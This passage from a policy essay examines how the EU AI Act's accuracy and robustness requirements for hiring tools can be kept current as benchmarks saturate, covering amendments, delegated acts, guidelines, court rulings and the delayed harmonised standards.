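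The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the formula counts questions. It divides by the square root of the number of questions, so 10,000 questions count as only 100. Akhtar and colleagues did this to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. With the full 10,000, the two-point gap would be clearly real and the index would be close to zero. When they used the full counts on their own data, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

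Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend with age was not statistically significant. Many benchmarks evidently stop distinguishing the leading models within two years. Keeping the questions secret did not seem to reduce saturation, although only four of the benchmarks were private. Tests with open-ended answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice tests. Larger tests were less saturated, but partly because the saturation formula assigns them less uncertainty.

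Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of a similar age. Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests, as one example, but its newer versions have aged quickly. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored below 1%. The November results in the table come from two articles by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

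| Benchmark | Early score | Score in November 2026 | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 18 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Below 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 8 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | No separate launch score | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 8 months after launch |

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 had no room left to improve after eight months on the adapted setup, but the test could still distinguish two of the strongest models on the standard setup. The date when it stops being usable is therefore open to dispute here too, even though the scores are exact.

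### What this means for Article 15(2)

Article 15(2) of the AI Act requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. The time between the Act's adoption and its application to hiring tools is about five times as long as AI systems took to reach a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. A benchmark designed for 2024 models could be useless for comparing the leading models by the time screening firms have to comply.

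A saturated test can still be useful to a regulator, who doesn't need to know which model is best. Suppose the five leading CV tools score between 96% and 97% on a test of factual accuracy, and a sixth scores 80%. The test is saturated at the top, but the regulator can still use it to identify the bad tool. Akhtar and colleagues also point out that saturation can be good news, since it may mean that models have mastered the task.

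The greater danger for the law is that a high score may no longer measure what it used to. Once a set of test CVs has been public for two years, developers may have trained their tools on it, or tuned them to its format without copying any answers. The tools then do well on those CVs but worse on real ones. Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing the questions, rotating hidden parts of the test, reporting uncertainty, and deciding in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark.

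Refreshing a test makes its scores harder to compare. A provider that declares 94% on a harder 2029 version may have a better tool than one that declared 97% in 2027. The instructions for use therefore need to give the test's version and date beside the score. They also need to describe the setup, because the same model gained almost 30 points on ARC-AGI-3 when the software around it changed.

### The pacing problem

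Lawyers call the difference in speed between technology and law the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defines it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as a situation "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". In a 2009 book quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), the writer Larry Downes made the stronger claim that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally.

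Andrew Askland wrote in the introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), edited by Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, that regulations often address "a snapshot of a technology". The Commission researchers' January 2020 report was such a snapshot, and it gave a fair account of a market dominated by supervised learning.

*Does Technology Require New Law?* (Friedman, 2001) describes three ways new technology can affect a legal rule. It can make the rule easier or harder to break or enforce, change the facts that justified it, or change the facts its categories assume, which may leave a category meaningless. For example, accuracy defined as "the share of correct classifications" has no meaning when a system writes an essay, because the system isn't classifying anything.

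In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, Lyria Bennett Moses criticises the metaphor of a race between law and technology, objecting that people who say law can't keep up rarely define what keeping up would mean. Most inventions need no new law. The law against murder, for example, applies whether the killer uses bare hands or an advanced device. Likewise, an employer that unlawfully discriminates is not excused because its software changed from a classifier to a generative model.

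In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), Bennett Moses separates obsolescence from other problems that new technology causes, including rules that cover too much or too little and uncertainty about how a rule applies. By this classification, much of the trouble with the AI Act's older terms is uncertainty. The accuracy requirement, for example, still has a purpose, but providers do not know what would satisfy it.

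### The case for neutral wording, and its limits

Since the late 1990s, the EU has usually responded to technical change with technology neutrality, which means regulating what a technology does instead of naming it. The argument is that a law that names no method will not need rewriting when the method changes. Ojanen reports that the EU's 2002 telecommunications rules still largely worked after the sector was transformed, because they were technology-neutral. The AI Act follows the same principle in its broad definition of an AI system and in Article 15, which specifies no metric.

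Bennett Moses uses car brakes to show the limits of this approach. A law requiring every car to have ABS, a particular braking technology, would shut out better brakes. A more neutral law could require a car to stop from a given speed within a given distance on a wet road. This treats all brakes equally but is still based on the assumption that cars avoid harm by stopping, so a car that bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit would fail the test. The only fully neutral version is a command to preserve human life, which no manufacturer could use to design a car.

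A fall in the price of an existing technology can also undermine a neutral rule, even if no one invents a substitute for the thing it regulates. Some American states wanted cattle to roam freely, so they let farmers claim damages for trampled land only if they had put up a proper fence. Fences were expensive at the time. Barbed wire then made it cheap to enclose huge areas, and the laws no longer kept the range open, although their wording still made sense.

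The AI Act has a similar hidden assumption in the phrase "intended purpose", which names no technology but presumes a particular use. Before the Act was final, the governments of France, Germany and Italy argued that separate rules for general-purpose models would violate neutrality, because the Act should regulate applications and not the technology itself. The final Act included such rules, which departed from neutrality but widened the law's reach. Ojanen concludes that the Act would have been badly out of date without them.

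This is good evidence that neutral wording does not guarantee durable law. It is weaker evidence that specific rules last, because legislators wrote them for models that were already in wide use, and it is too early to know how long this update to the law will last. In a 2025 analysis of nine policy documents, Ojanen also could not observe how the high-risk rules work in practice.

Bennett Moses recommends writing a law around the most general goal that people can still act on, and letting an expert agency fill in the details. The AI Act leaves much of that detail to standards bodies. Ojanen objects that industry dominates those bodies and that the details include political choices, such as how much risk the public should accept. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* rejects the aim of lasting rules because technology can change in ways that break a law's assumptions. It proposes modular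 rules that authorities can adjust as they gather evidence.

### Duties that change without an amendment

Some duties in the AI Act can already change without an amendment to its text. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and Article 8(1) requires providers to take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art". In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) explains that an appropriate measure must be effective and proportionate to the risk, and that the state of the art is the benchmark for comparing it with what competent developers can currently do.

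Suppose a new tool summarises CVs in December 2027, 3% of the factual claims in its summaries are false, and no affordable method does better. An authority might accept that error rate. If most developers can get below 0.5% by 2030, a new tool with a 3% error rate would be hard to defend. In Teichmann's view, the risk that a provider may leave in place has to shrink as methods improve.

The drawback is that it is unclear who decides when the standard has risen. A method is hardly "generally acknowledged" if it appears in one research paper, and probably is if every competitor uses it, but a screening firm may have to choose its design when the available methods fall between the two. Teichmann expects harmonised standards to settle many such questions, and scientific consensus or official guidance to help where there is no standard. Until then, a small firm has to guess what an authority will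 later consider reasonable, without the experts a large firm can pay to support its guess.

The state of the art in explanations may also get worse if models become better at ranking applicants but more of their reasoning becomes invisible. A provider could then match its competitors and still give recruiters less insight than a simple classifier did. An authority could object that a less explainable model was not an appropriate choice for hiring. The clause keeps the comparison current but does not specify whether to compare a product with other generative tools or with every tool that could do the same job.

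### Do precise rules age fastest?

The AI Act and related rules only partly fit a simple trade-off in which more precise wording guides people better but goes out of date sooner.

| Item | Wording | How it has aged | Guidance it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft criterion of 10^22 operations for general-purpose models | Precise | The Commission replaced it after three months | Clear |
| Two-week deadline for notifying the Commission of a model above the systemic-risk threshold | Precise | No obvious reason for it to age | Clear |
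| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI | Specific | Still works more than seven years after the 2019 guidelines | Clear in most cases |
| Duties based on intended purpose | General | Misfit within two years of the proposal | Clear for single-purpose tools |
| "Appropriate" accuracy | Vague | Can follow technical progress | Little so far |
| "Model flaws" | Vague | Unclear from the start | Very little |
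| GDPR right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" | Vague | Firmer since the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling | More than in 2018 |

The draft criterion and the two-week deadline are both exact numbers, but the deadline stays usable longer because it doesn't depend on how much computation developers use, which keeps changing. The duty to identify a chatbot as AI also lasts because it depends on what a person needs to know, whatever model the chatbot uses.

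General wording can fail early when it contains a false assumption, as "intended purpose" did, but it can also give useful guidance. Bennett Moses cites limits on market power as rules that work at a high level of generality and should treat unforeseen technologies fairly. The GDPR provision took longer to become useful, since it had applied for almost seven years before the Court of Justice's ruling. Unlike a benchmark, which is usually most informative when it is new, a vague legal term may give very little guidance until a court has interpreted it.

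The hypothesis therefore holds for numbers and tests tied to current technical performance, but not for precision in general. A drafter can often be precise about who must act, by when, and what they must tell others, while leaving the technical method open.

Comparing how long terms last also unfairly favours vague ones. It is nearly impossible to document that the word "appropriate" has become outdated, because a level of accuracy that turns out to be harmful was arguably never appropriate. A fairer comparison would also count the time a term is in the law while nobody can say what it requires. For the accuracy requirement, that time had reached 22 months by April 2026, when Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues still found no settled answer.

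## Changing the law: amendments, delegated acts, guidelines and reviews

If a term in the AI Act goes out of date, Parliament and the Council can amend the Act. The Commission can adopt a delegated act, an implementing act or guidelines, or report the problem in a scheduled review. A court can also interpret the term. These options differ a lot in how fast they work and how much they can change, and only an amendment can replace the words "accuracy" and "robustness" in Article 15.

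### Amending the Act

A full amendment goes through the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. Only the Commission can propose one, though Parliament and the Council can ask it to. Both must then agree on the same text, so either can block it. A full amendment can change anything in the Act, including articles, annexes and numbers.

The AI Act took a little over three years from proposal to adoption, but its 2026 amendment took less than eight months. The legislative procedure is slow when the institutions disagree or see no urgency, and most ministers would probably not consider the meaning of a technical term such as "robustness" urgent.

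### Delegated acts and the treaty

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, legislators can allow the Commission to supplement or amend only "non-essential elements" of a law. The law must define the aims, content, scope and duration of this power. The treaty doesn't define "essential". In *Parliament v Council*, a 2012 judgment on rules for patrols at the EU's sea borders, the Court of Justice held that the legislature must adopt any provisions that require political choices, such as how to weigh conflicting interests.

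By that test, the list of documents a provider must keep is a detail. Deciding how many false statements about job applicants the law should tolerate looks more like a political choice, because employers and applicants want different things. However, the test doesn't matter for Article 15, because none of the powers listed in Article 97 allows the Commission to rewrite it.

| Provision | What the Commission can change |
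|---|---|
| Article 6(6) and (7) | Conditions that exempt a listed use from high-risk status |
| Article 7(1) and (3) | High-risk uses in Annex III |
| Article 11(3) | Technical documentation in Annex IV |
| Article 43(5) and (6) | Compliance checks before sale, including which systems need an outside check |
| Article 47(5) | Content of the provider's declaration of conformity |
| Articles 51(3) and 52(4) | The computing threshold and the criteria for designating models with systemic risk |
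| Article 53(5) and (6) | Documentation of general-purpose models |
| Article 2(13), since July 2026 | Limits on high-risk duties where other product law protects people equally well |
| Article 30(2), since July 2026 | A list of AI technologies in the new Annex XIV |

The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council. The European Union confirmed in the 2026 amendment that both institutions have three months to object and can extend this by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority. Neither can rewrite the act. A new number can therefore become law three to six months after the Commission adopts it, or sooner if both institutions announce that they won't object. The original powers run until August 2029 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council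 opposes the renewal.

The Commission can add a use to Annex III only if it belongs to one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already there. One member state asked whether chatbots that offer emotional support should count as high-risk when they aren't medical devices. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) found that most of these chatbots fit none of the listed uses, and the Commission decided to monitor them. They don't obviously belong in any of the eight areas either, so covering them might take a full amendment.

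### Implementing acts and guidelines

An implementing act sets uniform conditions for applying a law without changing its text. The Commission drafts it, and a committee of member-state representatives votes on it. A qualified majority against the draft normally stops it. Parliament can object that the Commission is exceeding its powers, but cannot veto the draft.

The most important of these powers for accuracy and robustness is in Article 41, which is the closest the Commission can come to defining accuracy with legal effect. If the standards bodies don't deliver an adequate standard in time, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself, and products that meet them get the same presumption of conformity. It could, for instance, specify that providers of CV-summarising tools test for false claims and report the share of summaries that contain one. A provider could still use another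 method if it showed that this was at least equivalent.

The 2026 amendment removed some other implementing powers. The Commission can no longer approve codes of practice through implementing acts, and guidance with a voluntary template replaces the binding template for monitoring products after sale. The EU said it made these changes because it wanted harmonised conditions only where strictly necessary. Non-binding instruments are easier to revise, but companies are also freer to ignore them.

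Guidelines are the least binding of these instruments. Article 96 requires the Commission to write them on several subjects, including the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and to update them when necessary. The Commission must involve the AI Board. Guidelines can be late even though no other institution can veto them. Those on high-risk classification were due by 2 February 2026, but Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the Commission released only a draft on 19 May.

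### Scheduled reviews

The European Commission's *Article 112*, its help desk's copy of the review clause, sets several dates.

| Subject | First due | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III and banned practices in Article 5 | Within a year of entry into force in August 2024 | Every year while the delegated powers last |
| Areas in Annex III, transparency duties in Article 50, and supervision | 2 August 2028 | Every four years |
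| The whole Act | 2 August 2029 | Every four years |
| Enforcement | 2 August 2031 | No |

The only scheduled review that covers accuracy and robustness is the review of the whole Act, due 20 months after Article 15 starts to apply to hiring tools and more than ten years after the Expert Group's final guidelines. That review ends in a report, which does not itself change the law. The Commission can propose an amendment before the review if developments in technology make one necessary.

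The first annual review came out on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. The European Commission had consulted the member states, received 547 responses to a public consultation, and sorted 3,791 incidents from an OECD database. The incidents dated from January 2024 to May 2025, so the newest was already a year old by the time of the review. Nearly half were outside the Act's scope or sufficiently covered by other EU law, and about 30% deserved a closer look.

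That closer look found that the Act's bans on manipulation did not cover software that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, because the software doesn't manipulate the victims into doing anything. Parliament and the Council were already negotiating the 2026 amendment, and seven weeks after the report they signed it with a ban on such systems. The review documented the gap well, but it can hardly have alerted them to it.

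The review produced little on the high-risk list. Member states generally thought it was too early to change a list that nobody yet had to apply. Their view was reasonable, but it means annual reviews add little until companies and authorities have used the rules. Postponing the high-risk rules also delays the evidence for revising them.

### Court rulings

Courts can change how everyone must read a term without changing its wording. Suppose an authority fines a screening firm for inadequate accuracy and the firm challenges the fine in court. If the outcome depends on the meaning of Article 15, the national court can ask the Court of Justice to interpret it, and the country's highest court generally must. Parliament and the Council cannot block the interpretation, though they can amend the law afterwards.

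Getting a ruling from the Court of Justice takes years. The Austrian credit-scoring case that established a right to an explanation under the GDPR reached the court in March 2022, and the judges decided it in February 2025. Article 15 of the AI Act won't apply to hiring tools until December 2027, so a ruling on how it applies to them would be surprisingly quick if it came before 2030. The judges could decide whether "accuracy" means fitness for purpose, but they would be unlikely to set an acceptable error rate. They can also answer only the questions that national courts send them.

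### Can anyone redefine accuracy without an amendment?

| Channel | Article's wording | Annex | Number in the Act | Effect on accuracy and robustness in Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full amendment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can redefine or replace them |
| Delegated act | Only in a few named places | Most annexes | Yes, the computing threshold | Can change the documentation, or limit the duties for some regulated products |
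| Implementing act | No | No | No | Can offer a detailed way to comply |
| Guidelines | No | No | No | Can explain them without binding force |
| Scheduled review | No | No | No | Can recommend an amendment |
| Court ruling | No, but can settle its meaning | Same | Same | Can give a binding interpretation |

Only a full amendment can formally redefine either term for hiring tools. The Commission can achieve part of the same effect by changing Annex IV. If it required providers to document errors per summary as well as per claim, a firm could no longer present only its better figure. But the Commission couldn't use Annex IV to set a limit on errors.

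Machinery is an exception. The 2026 amendment exempted machines from the direct application of most of the AI Act and required the Commission to add AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation by delegated act. The added requirements must reflect the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 15, and apply by 2 August 2028. The EU requires a consistent level of protection, so the Commission can't simply lower the standard. But it will have to word the requirements to suit machines, and could explain there what robustness means for a robot arm. This wouldn't directly help with the CV tool. EU law could then have two descriptions of robustness, and the Commission could update the one for machines without a new law, but not the other.

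### How the definition of "AI system" became fixed

The Commission's 2021 proposal defined an AI system as software developed with one or more of the techniques listed in an annex. The annex had three groups: machine learning, approaches based on logic and knowledge, and statistical approaches together with search and optimisation methods. Article 4 would have let the Commission update the list by delegated act as technology and markets changed.

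The final Act has no such list, only the general definition based on inferring outputs from inputs. The wording of that definition closely follows one that the OECD revised in 2023. If the OECD revises its definition again, the Act won't change with it, because no delegated power covers Article 3.

The list would have covered large generative models, since it included machine learning of all kinds. Its main weakness was that it was too broad. Taken literally, "statistical approaches" covered a spreadsheet that fits a trend line to sales figures.

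The general definition is less likely to miss a new technique, but it leaves more doubt about simple software. In 2025 the European Commission published guidelines to help companies decide what the definition covers. They go through it element by element and exclude some simple systems, such as a forecast that only averages past values. The Commission can revise these examples at any time, but a court can disagree with them. Changes to the list in the 2021 proposal would have been binding.

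Neither approach covers a dangerous technology that falls outside its basic idea. The Commission could have added only techniques similar to those already listed, and today it can't use guidelines to bring in a system that doesn't infer anything. I think the legislators made the better choice, because covering every important system matters more than avoiding some disputes over whether spreadsheets count as AI.

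The 2026 amendment nevertheless brought back a list of technologies. Annex XIV gives codes to kinds of AI, including expert systems, machine learning on images, generative AI and "other emerging AI technologies", a group that includes agentic AI. The Commission can add, move or withdraw codes in light of technical progress. A list that will go out of date is sensible here because the codes only describe which systems an outside testing body is competent to assess, so a missing code doesn't take a product outside the law.

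### The 2026 amendment as a test

The European Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025 in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). According to the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and the presidents of both institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. The EU published it on 24 July and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules for hiring tools would have started to apply. The European Parliament's research service gives 29 May as the date the legislators adopted it, but EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) also reported the Council's approval on 29 June.

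| Rule | Earlier date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for listed uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking by generative systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The Commission originally proposed that the high-risk rules for listed uses apply six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the Council instead fixed the start at 2 December 2027. Companies can now plan for that date, but Article 15 will apply even if there is still no agreed way to measure accuracy. The Commission's version would have given companies less certainty, and its final deadline would have led to the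 same result if the standards came too late.

The delay also reduces the number of products that the rules will reach. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. According to the amendment, a single unit sold in time exempts later units of the same type and model. A screening firm that starts selling its classifier in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without meeting Article 15. The generative version is less likely to stay exempt, because replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change, though the Act doesn't settle this. A firm might keep an outdated model to avoid the new duties.

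### More time, and some repairs

The amendment did not define any of the four older terms or change Article 15. The main technical term it changed is "safety component", which helps decide when AI in a regulated product is high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that keeps a lift's doors from closing on passengers would have a safety function, but software that plans the lift's stops to save electricity normally would not. A component whose failure endangers people is still a safety component, whatever its purpose.

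Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. She mainly objects that the Act regulates too much and that its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. Someone mainly concerned with what "accuracy" means could agree that the amendment avoided the problem, but might want more detailed rules rather than fewer.

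The European Union justifies the delay mostly on practical grounds, saying that late standards, missing guidance and unprepared national authorities made compliance more expensive than expected. These are good reasons to delay the requirement, since companies can't easily comply with it while it is unclear. They are weaker reasons for leaving its wording unchanged, because the same uncertainty could return in 2027.

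The criticism is fair for accuracy and robustness, but too harsh on the amendment as a whole, which closed the gap on sexual deepfakes and also improved Article 25, though fewer people noticed that change. The new wording explicitly requires suppliers of AI models to make a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system, and authorities will be able to fine companies that break the rule. When somebody turns another company's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must also disclose the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, unless it has clearly ruled out such a use. These changes narrow the scope gap between the screening firm and the model's developer.

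### What the Commission had produced by December 2026

No delegated act under the AI Act appears to have taken effect by early December 2026. The first firm deadline is 2 August 2027, by which the Commission must specify which high-risk duties it will limit for products that other EU law already covers. The Commission has issued guidelines on banned practices, the definition of an AI system, general-purpose models and transparency, and it has issued draft guidelines on high-risk classification.

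The Commission does not appear to have published guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 yet. Its plans, reproduced in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, included guidelines on these high-risk requirements during 2026. The 2026 amendment sets no date for them, but it sets a date of 1 August 2027 for related guidance on regulated products. Guidance on monitoring products after sale is due on 2 September 2027. The rules apply to hiring tools three months later, so a firm that waits for this guidance will have little time to change its product.

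### California's annual advice on definitions

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. It regulates what these developers publish and report, and has no equivalent of Article 15 for products such as hiring tools.

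The law requires California's Department of Technology to assess new evidence every year and recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department has to consider, among other things, whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this.

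The department can only advise on the definitions, and the state legislature has to change them. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model by regulation. The EU arrangement is almost the reverse, in that the Commission can change its computing threshold itself but may go years without examining it, because its annual review covers only banned practices and high-risk uses.

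## Updating standards and codes of practice

The AI Act leaves most details of accuracy and robustness testing to harmonised standards, which experts can revise without amending the Act. The standards bodies have not yet finished the first version of the standard on accuracy and robustness. Developers of general-purpose models have had a code of practice since July 2025, but it has a weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard.

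### From a request to legal effect

Since 1985, the EU has limited many product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. The European Commission explained how this works for AI in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Article 15 sets an essential requirement, and a standard could specify how many CV summaries a screening firm should test, which errors it should count and how it should report them.

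The Commission starts the process with a formal request. CEN and CENELEC gave the work on AI to a joint committee, JTC 21, whose experts join through national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. The experts write drafts in working groups and look for consensus. Seven Commission officials follow the committee as observers. They explain the law and point out problems early, but don't vote or write the text.

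When a draft is ready, the national bodies open it to public comment and vote on it. The committee then deals with the comments, and a formal vote normally follows. The standard still has no legal effect under the AI Act until the Commission has assessed it and published a reference to it in the Official Journal. The assessors use a checklist that covers, for example, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests.

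By late October 2026, only EN 18286, on quality management, had completed the process for the AI Act.

| Step | Who acts | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission | May 2023, replaced in June 2025 |
| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21 | Working group led by Small Business Standards, which represents small firms |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies | In Germany, 20 February to 20 April 2026 |
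| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC | 12 July 2026 |
| Citation in the Official Journal | Commission | 14 October 2026 |

The German dates come from DIN (2026), and the dates of adoption and citation come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). CEN-CENELEC announced on 30 July, in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), that the standard was already published, although the European Parliament gives October as the month of publication. The standard began to give a presumption of conformity in October.

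### Revision and withdrawal

A committee can revise a standard whenever its members agree to, and CEN and CENELEC review each standard at least every five years. But the Official Journal refers to a dated edition, such as EN 18286:2026. If the committee produces a better edition in 2029, the Commission has to assess and cite it too. Until then, a firm that switches to the new edition may have less legal protection while using a better method.

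A standard can also turn out to be inadequate after the Commission has cited it. Suppose it allowed providers of CV summaries to report errors per claim and leave out the share of summaries that contain an error. Parliament or a member state could formally object that this doesn't satisfy Article 15. The Commission would then decide whether to keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it. Withdrawal would end the presumption of conformity, but the Commission could not rewrite the standard, because the standards bodies are responsible for its technical content.

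The Commission can therefore remove an outdated method fairly directly, but it normally has to request a better one from a committee it doesn't control.

### The record since May 2023

The Commission made its request more than a year before the AI Act became law and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed it. In June 2025 the Commission issued an updated request with a deadline of August, and they missed that too.

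By February 2025, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the standards' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. These problems are hard to fix late in the process, because changing the scope of one standard can create gaps or overlaps between it and others.

The committee couldn't simply adopt existing international standards either. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on managing AI within an organisation, and rejected it as a way to meet the Act's quality management requirement. It found that the two texts defined risk differently and had different aims. The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, whereas management standards usually define it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. For example, a biased hiring tool could pose little risk to the company if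 no applicant complains, but a serious risk to applicants.

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to speed up the development of standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the key standards would be available by the last quarter of 2026. The boards also allowed drafts that passed the enquiry vote to be published without the usual formal vote.

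When the European Parliament updated its briefing on 21 October 2026, ten weeks before the end of that quarter, every other standard was still in development. One of them is the draft on logging, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), which iTeh Standards offered for sale in a Slovenian edition dated July 2026.

EN 18286 took nearly three and a half years from the first request to citation. A provider that follows it, such as a screening firm, can be presumed to have the quality management system that Article 17 requires, including procedures for testing its products. But the European Commission stated in its 2025 request that the presumption covers only the requirements a standard addresses, so EN 18286 doesn't help the firm prove that a 3% rate of false claims is acceptable.

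The Commission took 94 days to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. If the accuracy and robustness standard takes as long, CEN and CENELEC will have to adopt it by 30 August 2027 for the presumption of conformity to be available on 2 December 2027, when Article 15 starts to apply to hiring tools. A firm that has to redesign its tests would need the standard earlier.

### What the accuracy and robustness standards cover

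The most important draft standard for Article 15 is prEN 18229-2, the second part of a planned "AI trustworthiness framework". Spain's AESIA (2025) expects it to become the foundational standard for assessing accuracy and robustness. It is a horizontal standard, meaning it covers all kinds of AI systems. Tamponi and colleagues argue that the planned horizontal standards don't yet offer the range of technical options the Commission requested.

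Outsiders can't easily check how far the draft deals with large generative models, because JTC 21 keeps its working documents confidential. A horizontal standard could formally cover these models but be of little use if, for instance, it just required every provider to choose suitable metrics and justify them, which Annex IV already requires.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI. Part 1, which Europe's standards bodies have adopted, is a technical report that surveys methods and sets no requirements. Part 2 covers formal methods, which are based on mathematical proof. Part 3, still in development when Tamponi and colleagues wrote, should add tests and metrics.

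Tamponi and colleagues object that the series leaves out other kinds of AI, such as decision trees. This limit does not exclude large generative models, which are also neural networks. But the metrics that Tamponi and colleagues cite from Part 1, including precision, recall and the F-score, suit fixed answers such as "high fit", not a two-page assessment of a candidate.

Part 1 also describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No product can do this, since even the best CV tool fails on a blank page. A usable standard would have to list the circumstances. For a generative tool, these should include hidden instructions and changes to the underlying model.

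Many of these standards take their terms from ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary of AI. The current edition dates from 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, and ISO and IEC have since started work on an amendment for generative AI. CEN and CENELEC adopted the 2022 vocabulary as a European standard, so they would have to adopt the amendment too. The amendment could stop committees from using the same word for different things, but it would not change the definitions in the AI Act. Defining generative AI also would not establish how providers should test it.

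### Spain's guide and the Commission's fallback

AESIA's robustness guide, last revised in December 2025, shows what providers can do in the meantime. Like the agency's accuracy guide, it is non-binding and provisional. Its two running examples are software that helps decide which employees to promote and software that classifies crime reports as true or false, where the worst error is to dismiss a true report.

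For the crime reports, AESIA describes a test that a small company could run. The tester picks equal numbers of true and false reports, makes new versions by randomly changing 5% of the words (ten words in a 200-word report), and checks whether the classification stays the same. If the tester makes 20 versions of each of 100 reports and the classification changes for 60 of the 2,000 versions, the rate of change is 3%.

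The result needs careful interpretation, because a random replacement can change a report's meaning, and then the label should perhaps change too. People also vary their wording less randomly, through synonyms, spelling mistakes and dialect. For a generative tool, the tester would also have to repeat the test on unaltered reports.

The guide goes beyond classifiers in one respect, by including a property called reachability. This is whether a system that acts over several steps can reach its goals and avoid states that count as failures. A provider could apply this to a hiring agent by defining "rejection sent without a recruiter's approval" as a failure and testing whether the agent ever reaches that state. The agency's example is more useful than a general instruction to be robust, but following the guide gives no presumption of conformity, and authorities in other countries can take a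 different view.

The common specifications in Article 41 are a stronger option for the Commission, because they do give a presumption of conformity. Even if the standards bodies' work is late or inadequate, the Commission can adopt them only if it has cited no suitable standard and does not expect to cite one within a reasonable period. If it later cites a standard on the same requirements, it must repeal any overlapping specifications.

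For accuracy and robustness, the missed deadlines satisfy part of this test. The condition about a reasonable period is easier to dispute, because the committee always has a new target date. In February 2026 the Commission said it wasn't planning common specifications at that stage. It said it might publish guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment.

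The Commission is waiting because standards reflect the state of the art and a consensus between industry and other groups. Its staff have experience reviewing drafts, but writing a test for CV summaries takes different knowledge. However, the Commission could revise common specifications without waiting for the committee, and anyone could read them for free in the Official Journal. Preparing a short specification now for the hardest parts of Article 15 would give providers something to rely on if the standard is late again, and the Commission could drop it if the standard arrives on time.

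### The code of practice for general-purpose models

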